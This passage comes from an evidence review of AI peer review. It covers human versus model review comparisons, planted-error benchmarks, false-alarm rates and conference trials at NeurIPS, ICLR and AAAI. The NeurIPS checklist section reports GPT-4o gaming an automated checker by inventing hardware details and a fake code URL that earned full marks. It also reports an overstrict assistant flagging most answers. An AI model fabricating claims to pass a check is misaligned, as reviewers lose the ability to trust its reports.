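King and Worthington cite two other 2026 studies that compared AI and human reviews of the same journal manuscripts, with opposing results. Rajakumar and colleagues found that, for 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, the referees raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors of a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews a model had written. The editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

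Researchers presented two smaller comparisons at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on the quality of scientific publishing. Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, had five models from 2024 and 2025 review submissions to BMJ journals, and an experienced editor rated the reviews on a standard eight-question form. In the preliminary data, the models averaged 4.12 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.70 for the human referees. The models also scored higher on constructiveness and on comments about writing, tables and figures. But these figures cover only five manuscripts and one editor's ratings. The full study will cover 200 submissions and add a second editor.

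For *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski had 73 people rate reviews of 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers work for the company that makes Symby, one of the tools tested. They acknowledge that their statistics don't account for several reviews being of the same manuscript.

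| Reviewer | Working alone | Working with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.3 | – |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Symby | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The person and the model together did better than either alone in every case, though the gain with Claude was very small. These models are now old, so the study is more useful for showing what affects such comparisons than for its ranking.

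### Why the comparisons disagree

The choice of model can reverse the result. In Livaudais and Iourovitski's study, the same raters rated GPT-4 slightly below the human reviewers and Symby well above them. The name "ChatGPT" has covered many models of very different ability, and Claude Opus 4.8 is much newer than any model in the Peer Review Congress studies. Better models probably explain part of the size of King and Worthington's result. But they can't explain why the *BMJ Open* referees did better than the AI while the human reviewers in Alahdab and colleagues' preliminary data did worse, unless Rajakumar and colleagues used a particularly weak version of ChatGPT.

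Judges' expectations also affect their scores. Livaudais and Iourovitski told half of their raters that AI might have been involved, and those raters gave an average of 3.0, compared with 3.7 from the others. That gap is larger than the one between the human reviews and the best model's. The raters identified which reviews came from AI with only 39% accuracy, so the suspicion probably lowered the scores of human reviews too. Editors who know that a review came from a model may rate it lower than King and Worthington's editors, who did not know that a model was involved.

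The choice of criterion probably explains the most about why these studies differ. Editors can rate a review highly for being constructive, or for commenting usefully on the tables, without checking that its criticisms are true. Models write polite, thorough reviews, so they do well on such forms. Biswas and colleagues found that authors, referees and area chairs in the AAAI-26 pilot also preferred the AI reviews on several criteria. The *BMJ Open* comparison assessed how detailed and varied the points were, and the human referees did better.

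Variety also depends on whether single reviews or whole sets are compared. Journals usually ask two or more referees with different expertise, who notice different things. King and Worthington compared one review with one review. Quite possibly, Claude's review is better than each referee's, but three referees together still raise more distinct points than three AI reviewers would. The high overlap between AI reviewers in the Nature-family study suggests this, although none of these studies compared whole panels directly.

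## Can AI reviewers find errors in papers?

A paper with a known error provides a clear test of an AI reviewer, which either points out the error or doesn't. Comparing the AI's review with human reviews is a poor substitute, because human reviews often cover only some of a paper's main problems and sometimes contain mistakes, as *CoCoReviewBench* points out.

Researchers get known errors either by planting them in good papers, as Biswas and colleagues did for SPECS, or by collecting papers whose authors have admitted a mistake.

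### Writing the answer key

Planted errors should be hard enough to test a reviewer and valid, so that a reviewer isn't penalised for being right. To produce such errors for *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 list the main claims of papers accepted at ICML 2025, then rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held but the text still read smoothly. A fresh copy of the same model removed the edits that looked too easy, then searched each altered paper after being told that a claim had been broken. The researchers discarded every error it found. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, of which about 5% survived. The final benchmark has 713 altered papers with one error each. Human checkers judged 110 of a sample of 118 errors valid, and most of the others restated a limitation that the paper already had.

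*Tampered ML* (2026) describes a stricter check in which people see the original and altered versions of an experiment side by side, without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder one. After choosing, they learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The models caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

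The detection rate depends heavily on how hard the experimenters made the benchmark. Xi and colleagues removed the errors that a model could find, and Litvak kept revising until the models failed more often. A conference therefore can't learn from either rate what share of ordinary mistakes a model would catch.

Using errors that people actually made avoids this problem. SPOT, the benchmark introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), has 91 errors from 83 papers, all confirmed by the authors or a retraction notice. But its answer key is incomplete. An author's note may mention one theorem when the error also invalidates others, and a paper may contain smaller mistakes that nobody listed. A reviewer gets no credit for finding these. A model can also name the right theorem for the wrong reason. And because somebody has already noticed every error in such a collection, these errors may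 be easier to find than those that remain undetected.

A third approach is to run a model on published papers without a list of known errors, then check every mistake it reports by hand. Xi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of this kind, by Bianchi and others, as a sign that the best models can detect and correct objective mistakes.

### How often do referees notice?

One of 79 human reviews (1.3%) caught a planted flaw in a conference experiment described in a survey of research on peer review by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Allowing for luck, the true rate for that flaw is unlikely to be above about 7%. Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4, now an old model, could identify certain flaws in the same line of work.

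The rate for other flaws could be quite different, since a wrong sign deep in a proof is much harder to see than a conclusion that contradicts the main table. Still, the result fits what referees report about how little they check. Jayaram and colleagues write that referees rarely check proofs in full even at STOC, a theory conference. An area chair can't easily tell which referees were careful. Shah found no correlation between referees' stated confidence or expertise and the quality of their reviews, judged by objective criteria such as whether the reviews contained false claims.

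Neither Xi and colleagues nor Litvak asked referees to review the altered papers, so those benchmarks don't allow a direct comparison of humans and models. Even a 40% detection rate might be far better than a busy referee would achieve on the same papers.

### The 165-paper audit

Alharbi found the lowest detection rates in a test of two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Alharbi calls the models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, "frontier open-weight", but they are not frontier models by 2026 standards, and the Pixtral version dates from November 2024.

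The sample included 50 clear accepts, 50 borderline papers and 50 clear rejects, plus 15 accepted papers whose original versions Alharbi had recovered. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. Some changed a number in the abstract so that it no longer matched the results, some reversed a conclusion that the data supported, and others misdescribed a figure. Alharbi left the evidence against each error in the paper, so a careful reader could have found the error.

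With an ordinary review prompt, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to check numbers against tables and claims against figures raised the rate to 22.2%. Liu and Shah found a similar pattern in 2023. GPT-4 struggled to find errors in 13 papers when asked for a general review but did better when told to look for errors. Xi and colleagues note that human reviewers also judge each criterion less well when they have to consider several at once. Adding an instruction to verify takes little effort, so conferences seem to have little reason to leave it out.

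Pixtral caught about two-thirds of the statistical claims that Alharbi had made invalid, for example by calling an improvement significant with a p-value of 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A reader can spot such an error within one sentence. Neither model caught any reversed trends under the ordinary prompt, although spotting one only requires comparing a sentence with a table.

Giving the models the figures made them worse at finding errors. Their odds of catching an error were about 1.5 times higher with the text alone. Qwen still gave scores 0.5 to 0.9 points higher when it had the figures, so it seems to have treated them as a sign of quality rather than as something to check. The review form had a field for comments on figures, with instructions to write "not assessable" if there were none, but half of the text-only reviews described figures anyway.

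The models' average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 for every group of papers, including the clear rejects. The human referees averaged 3.4 for the clear rejects and 6.8 for the clear accepts. Qwen, acting as editor, agreed with the conference's decisions 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average AI score of at least 6. Adding prestigious or obscure affiliations to the papers did not change the scores or the detection rates.

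Pixtral proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged whether the reviews had found the errors. Alharbi rechecked 63 of the judgements and agreed with 92.1% of them, so mistakes in judging probably don't explain the low detection rates.

### Newer models

| Test | Errors | Best system | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | 145 planted, machine learning | Pixtral-Large, told to verify | 25% |
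| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted, machine learning | GPT-5, up to ten passages per paper | 39% |
| Teo and colleagues | 1,164 planted, AI conferences | Three-pass system, four reviews per paper | 41% |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | GPT-5.5 with high reasoning | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight fields | GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview | 72% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 acknowledged, mathematics and computer science | Google's PAT | 90% |

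Detection rates from different tests don't show how much models have improved, because the papers, the difficulty of the errors and the grading all differ. In the FLAWS test, the model had to quote the faulty passages in order of importance. GPT-5's top choice contained the planted error in only 9.0% of papers, and its top three did in 19.2%. GPT-5 also found 31% of the errors it had planted, although a fresh copy of GPT-5 had already missed all of them. This is partly because the final test used a more lenient definition of a match, but it also suggests that a model that misses an error once may find it on another attempt.

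The judge model used by Teo and colleagues was somewhat strict. It recognised about 87% of the cases in which a review had found the contradiction, and almost never gave credit when there was nothing to find. Correcting for this would raise the share of contradictions their system caught with a single review from 28% to about 32%. They also used a model to map each paper's claims and evidence as a network, so they could plant contradictions at different distances from a main claim. AI reviewers caught fewer of the distant ones, which editors would probably rather miss than those close to a main claim.

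Nguyen and colleagues ran several models on the same altered papers, which gives the cleanest evidence on what improves detection. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 54.3%, and four cheaper models caught between 15% and 31%. OpenAIReview, an open-source system, has the model read one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. Using this system raised every model's detection rate, to 71.6% for GPT-5.5, and helped most with faulty reasoning, where an argument may depend on a passage several pages earlier.

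More complex systems don't always find more errors, though. Another open-source system, 'coarse, runs several agents in parallel and then filters their comments in an editing step. With each of the four cheaper models, it caught fewer errors than a single prompt did. The editing step may have removed some correct criticisms, as seems to have happened with the significance errors in SPECS.

The highest detection rate comes from Google researchers who tested their own system, PAT. Jayaram and colleagues used the 26 SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science that had errors in an equation or proof, 29 errors in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 16 of the errors in a single pass, and PAT, which runs on the same model, caught 26. The best score in the original SPOT study was 21.1%, but that study required an exact match with the answer key and included many duplicated figures, a different kind of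 problem. Google's grader accepted any logically equivalent description of the error, and one of the researchers checked each grade.

The sample has only 29 errors, so PAT's true detection rate on papers like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. The papers and the notices explaining their withdrawal were public before Gemini 3.1 Pro existed, so some of the answers may have been in its training data. Jayaram and colleagues write that a single model call on every arXiv submission would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers. This holds for the sample, but they did not measure how many correct papers the same call would have wrongly criticised.

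### Errors of omission

Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were deletions. In one case, Litvak removed a statement that the study was preregistered and that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and kept the one that worked, so a careful referee would ask about this.

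A missing sentence, unlike a wrong number, doesn't contradict anything else in the paper, so a reviewer has to know what a paper of that type should contain. Litvak cites *AbsenceBench*, an experiment in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they had both versions of the document. Machine-learning papers also have such omissions, for instance when authors don't mention how many settings they tried before reporting the best one.

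### False alarms

Because detection rates ignore false alarms, a high one can be misleading. Suppose that one paper in ten at a conference has a serious flaw. An AI reviewer flags 70% of the flawed papers, and it also flags 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 papers, 100 are flawed and the reviewer flags 70 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 sound papers. That makes 250 flagged papers, of which 70, or 28%, are actually flawed. In general,

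share of flagged papers that are flawed = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

where b is the share of all papers that are flawed, d is the detection rate and f is the share of sound papers that the reviewer flags.

Raising detection from 70% to 90% in this example only increases the share of flagged papers that are flawed from 28% to 33%, while halving the false alarms increases it to 44%. Most papers are sound, so even a modest error rate on them can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If a third of the papers were flawed, 64% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct, so a tool that works well on weak submissions may raise too many false alarms at a selective journal. In the original example, only 30 of the 750 unflagged papers are flawed, or 4%, compared with 10% before the check.

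I chose these rates for illustration.

The benchmarks come closest to supplying the 70% figure, but they measure the share of planted errors that a system mentions somewhere in its comments, which is easier than singling out the flawed papers. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 on ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022. It made about 22 comments on each of the weaker papers and 16 on each of the most highly regarded ones, so counting every comment as a flag would flag practically every paper.

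Litvak's results show how the number of comments grows with the number of errors caught. The last column divides one by the other.

| System | Errors caught out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Refine.ink (paid service) | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
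| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 (paid service) | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Litvak did not assess the other comments, and some may be correct, since the original papers had faults of their own. Pooling every system's comments raised the number of errors caught to 93, but the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments in total, or 364 per paper before removing duplicates, and somebody would have to read them all.

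Human referees also raise false alarms. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) calls a criticism "misinformed" if it rests on an incorrect premise, and proposes using language models to detect such criticisms in reviews. A fair comparison would count false alarms from both human and AI reviewers.

### Who does the checking?

Models can now generate criticisms very cheaply, but people need time to check them. Litvak paid about 30 cents per paper for GPT-5.5's reviews, which averaged 51 comments with high reasoning. If each comment takes two minutes to check, a person would need about an hour and 40 minutes per paper. Jayaram and colleagues consider a model that raises ten issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one. Ten readings would leave a person with about 100 issues to sort through. If the readings are independent, the chance that the critical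 issue is among them is only about 65%.

Authors can do this checking most easily, and they have the most to gain from it. In surveys after the trials of PAT, 35% of the 733 ICML respondents and 12% of the 124 STOC respondents said it had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, reported that it had found a fatal bug in his algorithm in time for him to fix it. While 65% of the ICML respondents and 56% of the STOC respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, over 90% in each group found it mostly or very helpful. Authors who had good experiences may have been more likely to respond. But it makes sense that authors tolerate false alarms from a tool that may also find a serious error in their paper.

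Authors also face false alarms in the reviews that decide whether a journal accepts their paper. The economist Joshua Gans, in *what to do about ai referee reports*, guesses that about half of the reviews he has received this year were substantially or entirely AI-generated. Some complained that a paper lacked formal proofs when the proofs were in the appendix. An author has to answer such a complaint politely and hope that the editor checks the appendix.

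At the rates in the example above, an AI reviewer would flag about 6,200 of ICML's 2026 submissions, of which about 4,400 would be sound. If the organisers did the checking, each of the 1,728 area chairs would have an average of two or three wrongly flagged papers. A mathematician might need a day to establish that a disputed proof is correct.

Some venues have decided that using AI to check papers is worthwhile. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal, evaluated how well several AI reviewers assess the soundness of submissions and is now deploying one of them, according to Kim and colleagues. Its referees need the help, since the journal now receives 500 submissions every 19 days, compared with about every 60 days in the past, as Jessica (2026) writes in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*. In economics, the American Economic Association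 and the Econometric Society have announced a partnership with Refine.ink to add its assessments to their journals' submission process. In Litvak's test, Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper, or nearly $9 for each error it caught, compared with about four cents for GPT-5.5. But it found errors that the general-purpose models missed, particularly in statistics and study design, and $50 is less than the cost of an hour or two of a specialist's time.

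## What happened when conferences tried AI reviews and AI feedback?

Conference organisers have also tried AI tools on papers under review, where a bad comment can keep a paper from being published. They began in 2024 with private advice to authors, then offered advice to referees, and in 2025 gave official AI reviews to the people who decide which papers to accept.

### NeurIPS 2024: a checklist assistant

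Authors who submit to NeurIPS must answer a checklist of 15 questions, such as whether the paper discusses its limitations, reports error bars, and gives a complete and correct proof of every theoretical result. They answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that compared authors' answers with their papers before submission. Only the authors saw the results.

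For each question, the assistant gave GPT-4 the authors' answer and justification, the conference's guidelines and the text of the paper. GPT-4 returned comments and a score of 1 for no issues, 0.5 for minor ones or 0 for critical ones. The researchers feared the model would be too harsh, so they showed authors the same orange "needs improvement" label for both lower scores.

The label was still too common to be useful. Every submission received it on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half received it on 12 or 13. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. In one case, the model mistook a thought experiment for a real experiment and asked for details of the setup. In another, it assumed that a study had human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability".

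Among the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. The share who had expected it to be useful was about 20 percentage points higher.

It is less clear whether the papers improved. Authors ran a paper through the assistant a second time in 40 cases, and in 39 of these they had rewritten at least one checklist justification. Over half of the rewritten justifications were more than twice as long as before, which may help referees find things in the paper but doesn't improve the research. Of the 35 authors who described the changes they intended to make, 14 planned to improve their justifications, the most common answer, and only six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing.

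Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could game the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions without changing the papers. GPT-4o had three attempts and saw the assistant's comments after each. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o described hardware that the paper never mentioned and made up a web address for the code. The assistant gave these answers full marks, although it had the paper to check them against.

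The assistant also tended to give more favorable assessments after real authors rewrote their justifications, so it rewarded added detail whether or not the detail was true. This did little harm at NeurIPS, where authors who added false detail would only have misled themselves, but it would matter if a conference used such a tool to screen submissions.

The trial had no comparison group, and the participants were volunteers who had responded to a blog post. They answered the follow-up survey for about a third of the submissions. The researchers found that respondents and non-respondents had started with similar expectations, but people annoyed by the tool may still have been less likely to respond. The surveys of PAT's users have the same weakness.

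### ICLR 2025: a randomised trial

The strongest evidence from a live trial comes from ICLR 2025, because the organisers randomly chose which reviews would receive AI feedback. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026.

The researchers divided the papers into three equal groups. For AI feedback, they selected none of the reviews in the first group, half of those in the second and all of those in the third. An hour after a referee submitted a selected review, an automated agent posted suggestions that only the referee and the program chairs could see.

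The agent looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Its developers did not design it to add its own criticisms. If a referee wrote that our student's theory was hard to follow, the agent might ask which steps were unclear, but it would not tell the referee that the lemma was false.

Five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, did the work. Two of them read the paper and the review separately and drafted suggestions. A third merged the two lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty suggestions, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Four automated reliability tests then checked that the feedback:

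- offered a constructive suggestion
- addressed the referee
- did more than restate the review
- had the right format

If the feedback failed any test, the system started over, and after a second failure it posted nothing. More than 96% of the feedback passed. But none of the four tests checked whether the feedback was right about the paper, so accuracy depended on the fourth copy of Claude.

The agent posted feedback on 18,946 of the 22,467 selected reviews. It found nothing to improve in another 2,692, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the tests.

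| Outcome | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Referee revised the review | 9.4% | 26.6% of those who received feedback |
| Average words added to the review before the rebuttal | 7 | 21 |
| Referee changed a score before the rebuttal | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Average length of the authors' rebuttal, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Average length of the referee's reply, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Referee changed a score during the rebuttal period | 30.6% | 31.7% |
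| Paper accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% (not statistically significant) |

The feedback clearly led some referees to revise. The first row somewhat overstates the effect because it leaves out the selected reviews that received no feedback, many of which were already good. But even if none of the referees who wrote those reviews had revised them, the revision rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%, more than twice the control group's.

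The other effects were small. Referees who revised after feedback added 80 words on average, but they were not a random group. For example, those who submitted early were more likely to revise, and may already have been more conscientious. The fair comparison is between everyone selected for feedback and everyone not selected, which shows a difference of 14 words.

### Did the feedback make reviews better?

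Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had drawn these reviews from referees who received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them, so the result describes referees who take most of the advice. Most referees did not, and by Claude's count they adopted about 18% of all suggestions overall.

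The revised versions were probably longer too. Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people who evaluate reviews are easily swayed by length, but they don't report a comparison that adjusts for length. The test also compared two versions of the same review, so it can't show that reviews in the feedback group were better overall than those in the control group.

In one example of a revised review, a referee had asked how a method performed on Llama, and the agent pointed out that the paper already had a table of results for Llama 2. The referee then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The new question was more specific, but it asked for another experiment from authors whose first one the referee had apparently overlooked.

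In another case, a referee complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The agent suggested asking how the method might work for other visual tasks and what difficulties would arise, and the referee pasted its two draft questions into the review word for word. The agent technically only clarified an existing criticism, but it wrote the most useful part of the comment.

The agent rarely told referees that they had misunderstood a paper, because it had to be certain and provide a direct quotation as proof. Nearly half of its suggestions asked referees to clarify their concerns about methods. The trial therefore shows that a model can get some referees to express themselves more precisely, but it provides much less evidence on whether a model can correct their mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that interviews and surveys with the referees also raised concerns about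 fairness and accountability.

The acceptance rates are also inconclusive. With about 3,850 papers in the control group and 7,700 in the other two groups combined, the results are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about three percentage points. Even a precise estimate would be a poor measure of quality. If better reviews led area chairs to reject 200 fatally flawed papers they would otherwise have accepted, and to accept 200 good ones they would otherwise have rejected, the acceptance rate would not change.

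Computational linguists are now trying a similar tool. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), referees in the field's shared reviewing system can paste the weaknesses from a draft review into a program called REVAS, which comments on qualities such as specificity. REVAS receives only that text, not the paper, which protects confidentiality but means it can't detect when a referee has misread the paper. In March 2026 it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the reviews improved after the referees edited them. This is weak evidence because REVAS measured the improvement. The organisers plan to check whether authors complain less about their reviews, which would be a better test.

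### AAAI-26: an official review for every paper

AAAI went further than NeurIPS and ICLR by having a model criticise the papers themselves. Biswas and colleagues' GPT-5 system wrote a labelled AI review for each of the 22,977 papers in full review for AAAI's 2026 conference. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5 and sponsored the conference, donated the computing credits.

AAAI reviews papers in two phases. Senior committee members could read the AI review in the first phase, when they decided which papers would advance to the second. According to the conference's instructions for reviewers, referees did not see it until the author response period in the second phase. This was sensible because it kept referees from borrowing from the AI review when they wrote their first reviews. Authors could reply to the AI review as they would to any other. AAAI also planned to have models summarise the referees'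 discussions for senior committee members, but the survey after the trial asked only about the reviews.

That survey attached a questionnaire to each review, human or AI. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "This review overemphasized minor issues" from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses and compared the average ratings of the AI and human reviews. The AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. The table shows the criteria on which they led by the most and all three on which they did worse.

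| Criterion | Advantage of the AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

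The AI reviews thus had a reputation for both finding and making more errors, as any reviewer that raises many objections would. Respondents judged whether the reported errors looked real, but nobody checked a sample of the live reviews to see how many were.

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% said it missed points a human would probably have caught. In the same group, 13.8% said it changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it did not. Authors were split almost evenly on whether it raised important points that the human reviews had left out.

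Respondents also left 320 usable written comments, which GPT-5.4 sorted into themes. The most common complaint was that the reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly, ahead of nitpicking and excessive length. Respondents praised the reviews most for turning criticisms into revisions an author could make.

### Who answered the AAAI survey?

Responding was optional, and authors submitted only 575 responses about the AI reviews, or one for every 40 papers. Enthusiasts and people who strongly dislike AI reviewing both had reason to respond, and the data don't show which group was larger. Before the trial, 57.8% of respondents had expected the AI reviews to be useful.

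Baumann and colleagues cite a survey that found more opposition, with 56% of ICLR 2025 referees not supporting official AI reviews. That survey and AAAI's asked different questions, and a referee may find an AI review useful but still object to a conference issuing it. Some AAAI respondents objected on principle, arguing that AI reviews undermine the trust and human effort that peer review depends on.

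Everyone also knew which reviews came from the model. The label could have lowered the ratings, as the mere suspicion of AI did in Livaudais and Iourovitski's experiment. It could also have raised them if people compared the reviews with what they expected from a chatbot rather than with human reviews, and 55.6% said the AI reviews showed capabilities beyond their expectations.

Authors had another reason to prefer the AI reviews, which carried no score and so could hardly be blamed for a rejection. Resentment of the referees doesn't fully explain this preference, though, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

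A less obvious problem is that different people rated the two kinds of review.

| Respondents | Responses about AI reviews | Responses about human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Referees | 1,305 | 879 |
| Senior committee members | 117 | 433 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 |

Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. The figures for the nine criteria pool all respondents, so any difference in how generously authors and committee members rate reviews could look like a difference between human and AI reviews. If authors rated both human and AI reviews 0 for thoroughness on average, and committee members rated both 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human ones 0.35. That gap is not far below the observed gap of 0.48, although neither group would have rated the AI reviews higher.

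This can't fully explain the real results, since Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group and found that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But the size of the pooled differences is unreliable, and the within-group figures are better evidence.

The trial's most serious limitation was its lack of a control group. Every paper in full review got an AI review, so nobody can say which decisions would have been different without one. The 13.8% who changed their evaluation are the closest thing to evidence of an effect on decisions, but the survey doesn't record whether they became more or less favourable, or whether they were right to change. If AAAI had withheld the AI review from a random half of the papers, it could at least have measured how much the reviews affected decisions.

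### Two trials from 2026

The experiment at NeurIPS 2026 deals with several of these problems. For each paper that a participating referee reviews, the organisers randomly assign one of three conditions:

1. The referee works without AI assistance.
2. The referee can consult a language model inside the reviewing website, with minimal guidance on how to use it.
3. The referee can consult the model, with more structured guidance.

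The same person may therefore review one paper unaided and another with help, which allows comparisons that don't depend on some referees being better than others. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which ones were written with help. The researchers also record referees' full exchanges with the model, which may show whether referees use it to understand a proof or simply ask it for weaknesses. The principal investigator is Joydeep Biswas, who also led the AAAI-26 team.

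Only volunteer referees take part, and only on papers whose authors agree, so the results may not apply to reluctant referees. Referees in the first condition could also use a chatbot privately, as some at ICML 2026 admitted doing despite a ban. That would make the conditions look more alike than they are. Area chairs may also prefer a longer or better organised review whether or not its criticisms are true.

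EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing, is running a smaller trial. Its *Call for Main Conference Papers* says authors can opt in to receive AI reviews and rate how useful they are, but the reviews are not used in decisions. The organisers promised to use either open-weight models on their own computers or commercial models that retain no data. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) adds that researchers are comparing the usefulness and factual accuracy of reports from AI tools.

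Asking about accuracy separately is an improvement, because authors can like a review that contains mistakes. Authors are best placed to notice when a reviewer has misread their paper, but they are less reliable judges of criticism that is correct and unwelcome. Keeping the reviews out of decisions protects the participants, but the trial therefore can't show how AI reviews affect decisions.

Neither team appears to have published results by early October 2026. The three trials have some researchers in common. Besides Biswas's role at NeurIPS, Jessy Li, an EMNLP program chair, worked on the AAAI-26 system. This lets the researchers build on what they learned, but it also means much of the evidence on live AI reviewing comes from people who have built such a system.

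### Plans for 2027

AAAI is continuing its pilot for the 2027 conference, using a system it revised in response to the first trial. The AI reviews and summaries will again include no ratings or recommendations, and people will make all the decisions. The conference will announce its final decisions on 30 November 2026, so any survey results will probably not appear before 2027.

ICLR 2027 will let referees use AI tools within limits. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who has a model write or edit part of a review to also submit the assessment they wrote themselves. The policy is not an experiment, but it would give the conference many pairs of original and AI-edited reviews, which researchers could study if ICLR allowed it.

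### Did better papers get in?

The completed trials measured whether people liked a tool, whether they revised their work after using it, and how much they wrote. All of these can improve without making decisions any better. ICLR also compared acceptance rates, but no trial has tested whether AI reviews or feedback led a conference to accept better papers.

Testing whether AI reviews improve a committee's decisions requires a judgement of quality from outside that committee. Organisers could send some papers to a second committee, as NeurIPS did in 2021, but agreement between the committees would not be enough. If both read the same AI review, they would probably agree more often even if the review was wrong.

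No one has counted how many real errors the AI reviews at AAAI-26 caught that every referee had missed, or how many sound papers they wrongly criticised. Biswas and colleagues measured error detection on older papers with planted errors and asked for opinions about the live reviews. If the AI review had found our student's false lemma, the survey might contain one more favourable rating, but there would be no statistic showing that the conference had avoided publishing a false theorem.

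The trials have not tested whether AI can reduce referees' work either, although the shortage of referees is the main reason for trying it. Each tool gave people more to read and left the number of referees unchanged. Authors in ICLR's feedback group wrote rebuttals that were 48 words longer, and AAAI's respondents complained about the length of the AI reviews. For its 2027 conference, AAAI still planned to assign three referees to every paper in the first phase.

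## How do referees themselves use language models, and does it change outcomes?

Referees were already using chatbots, often without telling anyone, before conferences began their official trials. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study led by Weixin Liang, which estimated that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at several computer science conferences. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found signs of substantial model-written text in 27% of the reviews for ICLR 2025, nearly double the share a year earlier.

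The most widely quoted figure is that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated, according to Emi (2025), *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*. Pangram Labs, which sells an AI-text detector, screened nearly all of the 76,139 reviews that ICLR (2026) later counted. Its detector labelled 15,899 as fully AI-generated, the same reviews that Baumann and colleagues drew on, and more than half as showing some AI involvement. Pangram ran the screening after Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, received oddly wordy reviews and offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference's submissions for AI text, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025).

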